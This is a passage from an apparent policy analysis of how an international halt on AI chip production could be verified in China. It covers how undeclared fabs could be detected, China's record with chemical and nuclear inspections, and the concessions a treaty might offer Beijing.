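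Purchase records show that somebody has bought chipmaking equipment, but not where it went. Patel and colleagues could still estimate Huawei's spending from them, even though many of the affiliates had unfamiliar names. The records will become less useful as Chinese suppliers improve. TrendForce reports that the memory maker YMTC, which once bought about half its equipment from American suppliers, is moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

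Of these sources, only insiders can say directly what a plant makes, but their accounts can take years to surface. The EUV project involved thousands of engineers, yet Reuters did not publish an account from people who knew about it until late 2025, months after the prototype was finished and about six years into the wider programme. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with about $1 billion in registered capital, and Reuters named it as the maker of the new scanners almost three years later, citing a single source.

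Rewards might bring whistleblowers forward sooner. Wasil and colleagues describe an American case in which three received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. They also warn that a determined government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Interviews at declared fabs could help find undeclared ones. Few people in China know how to run a 7-nanometre line, so if several of them leave SMIC at once, inspectors should ask where they have gone.

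These methods give better evidence together. A new building is weak evidence by itself, but a new building, two missing scanners and the departure of a dozen lithography engineers would justify demanding an inspection. Negotiators would have to settle whether China must accept one.

### Why a known fab is the likelier place to cheat

China could make undeclared AI chips in a fab that nobody knows about, or in a known fab that is supposed to be making something else. Using a known fab is much easier because its building, power supply, machines and staff already have an innocent explanation, and its purchases of wafers and resist would attract no attention. A known fab could also have secret chips ready in about eight months, which is how long JP Morgan estimates Ascends take to make. Building a new fab first would add perhaps three years.

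A thousand H100-equivalents would also require very few wafers. They equal about 2,000 Ascend 950s, whose dies would take between 50 and 210 wafers, or fewer than ten boxes, allowing for packaging losses and the range of yields considered earlier. A secret fab would make sense only for a government that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips, which would also require hidden packaging and a great deal of memory.

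Good monitoring at SMIC's advanced lines would make cheating there riskier, but the obvious place to cheat instead would be another known fab. Many of China's immersion scanners are probably in fabs that make memory or 28-nanometre logic. McGuire suspects that some of SMIC's supposed 28-nanometre sites are doing more advanced work. If inspectors monitored only the plants that China declared as 7-nanometre fabs, these other fabs would be the best places to hide production.

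A treaty should therefore cover every fab with an immersion scanner, whatever it claims to make. Inspectors could start by comparing the scanners' workload with the fab's declared output, without following every wafer. Suppose an ordinary 28-nanometre wafer takes 10 immersion exposures and a 7-nanometre wafer takes 40. A fab that secretly made 500 advanced wafers a month would use scanner time that could have produced 2,000 ordinary ones. If it normally makes 30,000 a month, its ordinary output would fall by about 7 per cent, which managers could blame on weak demand unless inspectors had the scanners' logs. Chips at 16 nanometres and below also use a different transistor structure, so inspectors could look for the special tools needed to make it.

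A wholly hidden fab would become more plausible over a long halt. Chinese scanners would improve, foreign suppliers' service records would cover a smaller share of the machines, and a government would have time to build slowly. It would be more plausible still if construction began before the treaty, when China had no duty to declare anything. Inspectors should try to account for every scanner in the first year, while foreign sellers can still say where most of them went.

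## China's record on chip secrecy and foreign inspection

Other governments can look for fabs by satellite and ask foreign toolmakers for their records without China's permission. But inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count dies at SMIC or retest its rejects. Beijing's past behaviour is mixed evidence of whether it would agree. The Chinese government has become more secretive about chips, yet it says that international inspectors have visited China's chemical industry more often than any other country's.

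### Chips in national policy

In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee made "technological self-reliance and self-strengthening" a key goal in its proposal for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. Sylvia Ma reported in the South China Morning Post that this was the first time in at least a decade that self-reliance had been a major goal. The full plan, which followed in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

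Those measures cover integrated circuits, but the strategy no longer centres on chips. According to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, the plan mentions AI far more often than integrated circuits and gives computing power its own chapter. A treaty that capped China's computing power would therefore conflict with a central aim of the plan, unlike one that only counted chips.

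Xi Jinping has personally linked chips to sovereignty. On a call with President Biden in April 2024, he said American controls were meant to "suppress China's trade and technology development". American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* reports that he apparently treated the controls as a red line almost on a par with American support for Taiwanese independence. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China had to master high-end chips. In August 2026, Li Chao, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to step up work on key chip technologies across the whole supply chain, according to Ma Tong in the state-run Global Times.

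The state also pays for much of this. Its main chip fund, known as the Big Fund, began a third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in registered capital. American Affairs describes an argument inside the government over whether the fund or Huawei should lead the industry. The NDRC, which wanted to let Huawei act freely, seemed to have won by late 2024. If so, Beijing relies on Huawei to run its chip policy and would take its objections to inspections very seriously. Huawei is also the company that inspectors would watch most closely.

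Officials have also pressed buyers to choose Chinese chips. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. That November, Reuters reported guidance that state-funded data centres should use only domestic AI chips.

New American restrictions are also leading Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei chips leave fewer records outside China than the Nvidia chips they replace.

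### Restricting what outsiders can learn

In May 2024, the Chinese Semiconductor Industry Association warned the industry not to disclose technical information to the media or outside consultants. An American Affairs article compares this to supercomputing, where China stopped announcing new machines after the United States restricted exports to Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015. The article predicted that continued pressure would make Chinese AI developers more secretive too. So far, the prediction has held more for chips than for AI models, many of which Chinese companies still release openly.

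On 9 October 2025, the Chinese government put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, including TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made. *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that TechInsights had exposed some of Huawei's most closely guarded secrets since 2023, including Huawei's continued use of foreign chips.

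The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the group as a whole of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, of making "egregious statements concerning China" and of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last charge seems to fit TechInsights best, though the ministry didn't mention teardowns.

The terms of the listing are more revealing than the stated reasons. Earlier listings had mainly banned companies from trading with China or making new investments there, according to *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), a bulletin from CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body. This time, the ministry also barred everyone in China from dealing with the listed organisations. The ban specifically names sending them data or sensitive information, according to a notice republished by the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau.

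The listing is probably still in force, since the tracking site Digital Policy Alert shows it as active. China lifted or suspended some measures against American companies in November 2025 after trade talks, but that relief applied to companies it had listed in March and April, according to the law firm Akin Gump's bulletin *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025). TechInsights still writes about the industry, and its *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) covered new American restrictions on SMIC and CXMT in June 2026. The company can still examine chips that it obtains outside China, but an inspectorate couldn't hire it to examine samples inside the country unless Beijing made an exception.

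In August 2026, China took similar action against organisations that trace supply chains. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) lists six American organisations that the commerce ministry punished for supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang. They include Altana, which maps supply chains with software; the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group whose members have their suppliers' factories audited; and Applied DNA Sciences, which can test where cotton was grown. The ministry was retaliating for American import bans on more than 40 Chinese companies, and it described its response as restrained. Chip inspectors would do similar work, mapping suppliers, auditing factories and testing samples, though Beijing's complaint was that these organisations did it for a foreign government's sanctions.

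The same month, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau, the Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exceeded its jurisdiction in the way it investigated Chinese organisations during a subsidy case against the retailer JD.com. China had not agreed to the inquiry beforehand in either dispute, whereas inspectors working under a treaty would have its consent, at least formally.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

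On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would also require permission to export design technology for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips. In a 2.5-dimensional chip, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, so the category probably includes at least some of Huawei's Ascend chips.

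The draft also covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Chan (2026), *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. But it exempts foreign customers who use a model over the internet through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public is also exempt.

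The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said that "the vast majority" of AI technologies could still be exported freely. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told the Global Times that such lists help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. He noted that the United States, the European Union and Japan control technology exports too. Public consultation ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

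The draft is weak evidence that China would refuse a chip count, because it restricts designs and know-how, not production figures. It could still hinder inspectors, because a detailed image of an Ascend die or package might count as design technology, and an inspector might need an export licence to take it out of China. A treaty would need to exempt the inspectorate or require the images to stay in China. The coarse wafer photographs proposed earlier would be easier to defend, since nobody could copy a circuit from them.

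### What Huawei publishes by choice

Huawei discloses a lot about its future chips. In September 2026, it set out plans to release a new Ascend chip every year through 2029. The Ascend 970 is planned for 2028, and the company says each generation will double the computing power of the last. Huawei also publishes the size of its clusters, which will soon link up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times.

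Huawei is much less open about production than about its future chips. It doesn't publish its yields, how many Ascend chips it makes or who makes their memory. This makes commercial sense, because customers need to know what they can buy in 2028, while yields and production figures would mainly help competitors and American officials.

Inspectors could make some use of the roadmap by asking for reference images of each new die before SMIC started making it. They could then ask for an explanation of any large die that matched no announced product. Customers are a better source of information on quantities. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

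### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia weakened to sell in China under American rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged security risks. Some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. The regulator added that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

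Xinhua's report gives no technical evidence that the H20 could do either. Nvidia said its products had no back doors, meaning hidden ways to access or control them remotely (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). The timing also suggests another motive. Washington had just reversed an effective ban on H20 sales, Chinese officials were already telling companies to avoid the chip, and a security scare would have helped Huawei.

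Even so, Beijing had reason to worry, since American lawmakers were openly asking for tracking. Beijing would probably raise the same objection to some of the verification tools that Western researchers propose. Location checks that rely on a chip's replies to trusted servers would closely resemble the "tracking and positioning" that the regulator complained about, especially if Americans ran the servers. A secret key inside each chip would raise similar suspicions if foreigners had designed the circuit.

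Cameras, seals and counts at the factory gate don't require changing the chip. Inspectors can also read a chip's physical fingerprint in person without changing it, if the chip already has the necessary circuits. The H20 dispute is therefore a reason to prefer these methods, though it doesn't show that China would accept them.

### Inspections of chemical plants

China has far more experience with foreign inspectors in its chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Many ordinary industrial chemicals could also be used to make them, so governments declare the civilian plants that handle or produce certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these plants.

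By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office. The paper says that no other country has declared more industrial sites or received more inspections. The other 193 inspections presumably include visits to places where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. In a July 2025 statement to the OPCW, China also said it had always submitted "high-quality declarations on time". The quality of those declarations is hard to judge from outside, but the OPCW knows how many inspections it has carried out, so China would gain little by inventing the total.

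These inspections are much less intrusive than the chip monitoring described earlier.

| | Civilian chemical plants in China | Declared chip plants under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 18 visits a year across the country | Every day at each main plant |
| Length | Usually one to four days | Permanent |
| Notice | Usually two to five days | None for routine counts |
| Main question | Is the plant making banned or undeclared chemicals? | Where did each die go? |
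| Most sensitive information | Processes and customers | Yields, customers and ways around export controls |

If all 18 visits lasted four days, inspectors would spend 72 days a year in Chinese chemical plants, compared with 365 days for a permanent post at a single fab. The treaty also caps visits to most kinds of civilian plant at 20 a year per country, however large the country's industry.

China has asked for changes to the inspection system. The white paper mentions an April 2023 position paper that called for industry verification to be "more reasonable and more efficient". That could mean fewer visits to China, which receives the most, or a more sensible choice of plants to visit.

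The chemical inspections are good evidence that Chinese officials can prepare declarations, organise visits and get private companies to cooperate over many years. They are weaker evidence that China would cooperate in the same way with inspections of chip factories. China says it has no chemical weapons, and honest inspections of civilian plants help to confirm this. Inspectors at SMIC would be examining an industry that the government considers vital and that the United States is trying to hold back.

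### Inspections of nuclear sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require China to accept inspections, because it recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states. China volunteered for some in an agreement with the IAEA that took effect in 1989. China lists the civil facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. China can take a facility off the list.

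In practice, the IAEA has inspected only a few Chinese nuclear facilities, including a power reactor, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province. The enrichment plant is the closest comparison to a fab, because its machines are secret and inspectors have to check what goes in and what comes out. Russia supplied the centrifuges, and the two countries worked out with the IAEA how to inspect the plant without revealing how the machines work. China has therefore allowed this kind of inspection at least once, though the secrets were mostly Russian.

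China's Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA, took effect in 2002, earlier than any other nuclear-weapon state's. In countries without nuclear weapons, such a protocol normally gives inspectors access to more sites, including undeclared ones. China's is much narrower and mainly requires it to report its nuclear dealings with those countries, which helps the IAEA look for secret programmes elsewhere.

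China has kept its military sites closed. Its white paper on arms control says that each country should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and "in accordance with their national conditions". It argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, so it puts a promise not to use nuclear weapons first ahead of disclosing warhead numbers. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gave only limited insight into why China is expanding its arsenal. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that detailed transparency was never likely.

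China also sent the IAEA a yearly figure for its civilian plutonium for about two decades, but stopped after 2017, while it was planning new plants to extract plutonium from used fuel. Because the reports were voluntary, stopping them did not break a treaty. A voluntary chip declaration could end just as easily, perhaps when output started to rise quickly.

### Where China resisted inspections in negotiations

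China was more reluctant when other countries wanted the right to demand an inspection. In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996, the United States wanted to be able to request inspections based on evidence from its own satellites and other intelligence. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, objected that this would favour the few countries with advanced technology and could encourage spying. China wanted requests to be based on data from an international network of monitoring stations instead.

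Negotiators also argued over how easy it should be to start an inspection. The United States preferred a rule that made it fairly easy, while China wanted a large majority to agree first. They settled on requiring approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. The final text allows evidence from national technical means if a country obtained it in accordance with international law. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any use of verification for espionage.

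Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so the inspection rules have never come into force. China has still helped with the parts of the treaty that don't involve searching its territory on demand. The white paper lists five monitoring stations in China that the treaty's organisation has certified since December 2016, and a sixth certified in August 2025.

This dispute matters for undeclared fabs because a request to visit one would probably rest on satellite images, purchase records or an informant, and Beijing has previously objected to relying on such evidence. Beijing would probably also want a vote before any inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it could use its veto.

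China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, despite having had reservations during the negotiations about its rule on short-notice inspections. Under that rule, any member can demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organization's Executive Council vote to stop it. No country has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether China would cooperate with one.

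China is not always the party more reluctant to accept verification. The white paper calls for a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001. China can easily support a protocol while another country blocks it, but that support would make it awkward for China to argue that inspections are wrong in principle. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the white paper, unlike its predecessors, has a full chapter on emerging fields, including AI and technology controls. The foundation interprets this as a sign that China wants to help write the rules.

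### Has China opened an industry under foreign restrictions?

There seems to be no public case of China letting international inspectors monitor production in an industry that other countries were trying to hold back. The chemical inspections don't qualify, because foreign governments have sanctioned individual Chinese chemical companies but haven't tried to stop the industry from advancing.

Civil nuclear power in the 1990s is a closer case. The United States suspended nuclear exports to China from 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, until 1998. China's 1988 inspection agreement with the IAEA remained in force throughout. But China had signed it before the suspension and could still buy nuclear technology from France and Russia. The case shows only that China didn't end inspections in response to American restrictions.

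Visits by American officials may be the most relevant precedent. The Commerce Department checks what some Chinese companies do with American goods, but it needs the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation. In October 2022, the department announced that it would put a company on a warning list if a government blocked a check on it for 60 days. After another 60 days, the company could face much tighter restrictions. That December, the department took about 25 Chinese organisations off the list after completing its checks.

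China therefore let in US officials, even though the US was restricting Chinese companies, soon after refusal began to carry a definite penalty. But the visits were short and only dealt with American goods. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department has continued to have trouble carrying out checks in China, so even this access was unreliable.

The foreign engineers McGuire describes at SMIC have had much closer access, so it must be acceptable for foreigners to be near the machines, at least when the fab needs their help. But inspectors wouldn't be there to help the fab, and their job would be to report what they saw.

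Judging by this record, China would be most likely to accept an international body that counted chips at the exits of declared packaging plants, under a treaty that applied equally to the United States. A permanent post beside SMIC's test area would go well beyond anything China has accepted in its chemical industry. China would be even less likely to accept searches for undeclared fabs based on American intelligence, since it fought a similar proposal in 1996, when it had much less to lose.

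## What an agreement would have to offer Beijing

China might let an international body count chips at the doors of its packaging plants. Other governments would have to answer Beijing's objections, and probably offer something in return, to get inspectors into SMIC's test area. Beijing doesn't appear to have published a position on chip inspections under a halt, so analysts have to infer most of these objections from what it says about export controls, AI and Taiwan.

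### Giving Washington a list of targets

Inspectors would learn which plants make Ascend dies, which foreign machines those plants use and who supplies the memory for the chips. American officials could use that information to choose their next sanctions.

This fear is an inference, but Beijing has publicly condemned the sanctions. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk that the chips would be diverted to China. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

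Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, has openly argued that without AI talks, Washington would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was referring to conversations between officials, and a permanent post at a fab would reveal far more.

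A treaty could forbid governments from using inspection data to impose sanctions. That rule would be weak alone, because the US Commerce Department could say it had learned the same facts from a satellite image or an informant. It would be better to bar other parties from imposing new restrictions on a plant, whatever the source of their information, as long as China declared the plant and let inspectors in. This would also give the hidden owners of plants like those in Guanlan a reason to declare them. Washington would probably want exceptions, such as for plants that supply the Chinese military, and each exception would make the protection less valuable to Beijing.

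International inspectors would help too, but Beijing has reason to be wary of them. In January 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover in United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also gives special weight to independent verification by the United States and China, so Washington might expect to see the raw data. One compromise would be to keep detailed records in China, under the international body's seal, and send governments only totals and warnings.

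The biggest concession would be to ease the export controls. There is a reasonable case for this, since Washington uses the controls to slow Chinese AI, and a halt would limit training directly. Scher and colleagues propose export controls aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. But advanced chips also have military uses that a halt wouldn't cover, and better chipmaking machines would let China expand production faster if the agreement collapsed.

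Washington would therefore probably offer finished chips for declared data centres before it offered chipmaking machines. Beijing may want the machines more, because it has been telling companies to buy domestic chips. In September 2026, the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed for China still weren't moving (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Promising no new restrictions might be an easier first step. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks it is very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" (quoted in China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

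### Would Beijing believe an American promise?

Beijing would probably not trust an American offer at first. China's commerce ministry complained that the November rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Days earlier, a China Daily editorial had argued that Washington contradicts itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026).

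Trump's cabinet is also divided over how to respond to advanced American chips reaching China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing blame such divisions for the latest restrictions.

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a poor guarantee for a halt that might last decades, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the next president could drop an informal promise. A treaty would be stronger, but it would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress could still later pass a conflicting law.

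Beijing would therefore want some of the benefits before giving access. Each stage of Scher and colleagues' proposed plan could trade a specific concession for specific access, such as continued servicing of SMIC's scanners for the service records.

China would also need a way to respond if Washington broke its word. Otherwise it would probably expel the inspectors, which would end the count. The treaty could let China restrict exports of critical minerals instead. China already has that leverage. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026.

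### Would a cap freeze China far behind?

The draft treaty would let its Executive Council cap production. Because Huawei's output is still under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, Beijing could reasonably suspect that such a cap was meant to preserve the American lead.

Beijing has already voiced a similar suspicion. After Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI in September 2026, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump, by contrast, called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

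An arms treaty that held one country to a lower limit than its rivals has failed before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

The next table compares five possible terms. In the table, each side starts with one year's output at 2026 rates, which is 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia and 1.1 million from all Chinese designers, and a fifth of the chips fail each year. Both assumptions are illustrative, and many of Nvidia's chips are outside the United States.

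| Terms | American side after five years | Chinese side after five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep producing at 2026 rates | 84.9 million | 4.1 million | 21 to 1 |
| Neither makes any more chips | 7.5 million | 0.4 million | 21 to 1 |
| Both may make 1.1 million a year | 11.2 million | 4.1 million | 2.8 to 1 |
| The same, and the American side first destroys half its stock | 7.5 million | 4.1 million | 1.8 to 1 |
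| Both may make 1.1 million a year, and China may use a fifth of the American side's chips | 9.0 million | 6.3 million | 1.4 to 1 |

A complete production ban sounds even-handed, but it would preserve the American advantage for as long as chips last. With equal ceilings, the gap shrinks as old chips fail:

*Gap after t years = starting gap × (1 − share of chips that fail each year)<sup>t</sup>*

If a fifth of chips fail each year, the gap halves about every three years without anyone destroying a working chip. But Nvidia would have to cut its output by 95 per cent, and since it also supplies most of the rest of the world, Europe, Japan and others would have to share what was left.

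The 1987 missile treaty is a precedent for larger cuts by the side with more weapons. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. But governments owned those missiles, while companies own most AI chips and would want compensation. Half of the American stock in the table would cost about $360 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, although newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power.

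Shared computing would avoid that waste. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as a reason to join. Five per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be slightly more than all Chinese designers together make in a year. Washington could cut China off from chips held in the United States, and the November rule is already meant to restrict China's remote access to American AI technology. Beijing could keep any chips held in China after leaving the agreement. A monitored data centre in a third country seems the best compromise.

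China would also be less far behind at the start of a halt than the gap in chips suggests. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A halt would therefore freeze the models at nearly the same level. This gives Washington its own reason to object, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead.

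Chips would still matter if the halt collapsed. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 300 times what DeepSeek-V3 took, would take 11 days on 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 12 hours on 23 million. Those times assume the draft's optimistic training speed and that every chip could work on the same run. A ten-day lead might not be decisive, but the American side could also run about 21 times as many experiments and copies of the finished model, so Beijing's objection would still be partly valid.

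### What China would need to inspect

Both governments say they want reciprocity. In Shenzhen, Xi described a relationship built on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so China would want as much access to the American supply chain as it gave the United States to its own.

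| Site | What inspectors would count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Orders, serial numbers and buyers | It owns no fabs, so its records would need checking against TSMC's |
| TSMC in Taiwan | Wafers, good dies and finished packages | Taiwan's legal status |
| TSMC in Arizona | Wafers and good dies | American limits on showing technology to foreigners |
| Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | HBM stacks and their buyers | South Korea would have to cooperate |
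| American data centres | Installed chips | Some belong to military or intelligence agencies |

Inspectors would also have to cover American companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google, Amazon and AMD. Otherwise China could complain that Washington had left an obvious gap.

The American side would have more chips to count, since Nvidia's 2026 output is about 16,000 a day, four times Huawei's. If the agreement set its margin of error in H100-equivalents, TSMC would also need tighter checks than SMIC, because only about 260 Nvidia chips equal 1,000 H100s.

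American law would be an obstacle to inspections in Arizona. The United States treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even on American soil, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to walk through the fab. Congress could create an exemption, but many members would dislike having Chinese inspectors at the country's most advanced chip plant. There is some precedent, since Soviet inspectors lived beside the rocket-motor plant in Utah.

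### The problem of Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. Beijing would refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a separate state, and Taiwan's government would refuse to let Beijing sign for it. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan and couldn't sign for it either.

Xi regularly raises Taiwan with Trump. At the White House in September 2026, he urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He raised it again in Shenzhen, where, by the Chinese account, Trump said the United States did not support independence. Beijing might try to use chip inspections to win a further concession on Taiwan's status, though that is an inference.

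Scher and colleagues offer nuclear safeguards in Taiwan as a model. The IAEA recognised Beijing as China's representative in December 1971, and Taiwan lost its membership. Inspections continued under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan's government and the United States. The agency treats its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental, so it can inspect nuclear sites there without recognising Taiwan as a state.

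A chip inspectorate could make a similar agreement with Taiwan's authorities and TSMC. Taiwan wouldn't have to join the treaty, and the United States could guarantee its cooperation. Taipei would almost certainly reject inspectors from mainland China, so the inspectorate would have to send people from other countries. China would then have to trust their reports, just as the United States would have to trust international inspectors at SMIC.

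Taipei might be less willing to cooperate on chips than on nuclear material. Beijing and Washington both wanted to keep Taiwan from getting nuclear weapons, and Taiwan relied on American nuclear supplies. A production cap would hurt TSMC, Taiwan's most valuable company. Many Taiwanese also believe the world's dependence on TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack. Under the nuclear model, Taiwan would have no vote on the cap, so it would probably want economic compensation or a security promise from Washington. Beijing would object strongly to a security promise.

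### Counting chips without revealing how they are made

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. China hasn't publicly objected to a chip treaty on these grounds, but its draft controls on exports of chip design technology suggest that it would.

During a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. Negotiators could agree on similar rules for a fab, including a route from the entrance to the test area. Staff would cover screens and control panels along the route but leave the outlines of the machines visible so that inspectors could count them. Inspectors would learn the numbers of wafers and dies, but not the temperatures, gas mixtures or order of steps that make up the process recipe.

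The camera that checks wafers against reference images could also protect the chip design if it showed inspectors only whether the wafers matched. But inspectors might worry that a Chinese-built camera would report false matches, and SMIC might fear that a foreign-built one would be used to copy its chips.

Researchers who study how to verify nuclear warheads have a solution that might work here. The two sides build ten identical devices, choose one at random for the plant and take several of the others apart. This should reveal the tampering if someone has altered all ten, and if someone has altered only one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is the one in use.

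Some secrets would still get out. Inspectors could work out the yield from the counts, and an experienced engineer can learn a lot from a room's layout. They would remember what they had seen even if the inspectorate banned them from working for chip companies for several years after they leave.

TSMC has more to lose than SMIC because its manufacturing is years ahead, so Washington and Taipei would have strong reasons to want the same limits in Arizona and Taiwan. That should make the limits easier to negotiate.

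### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI and trade in the same talks could make it easier to offer Beijing export-control relief in exchange for inspections.

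During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents the channel would cover.

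On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover ways to test advanced models before release, how to keep human judgement in command, and a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

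Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention chips, export controls or verification, though the two sides may have discussed chips as part of their trade concerns. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

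Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An agreement to count chips would need far more detail.

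### Would fear of superintelligence overcome distrust?

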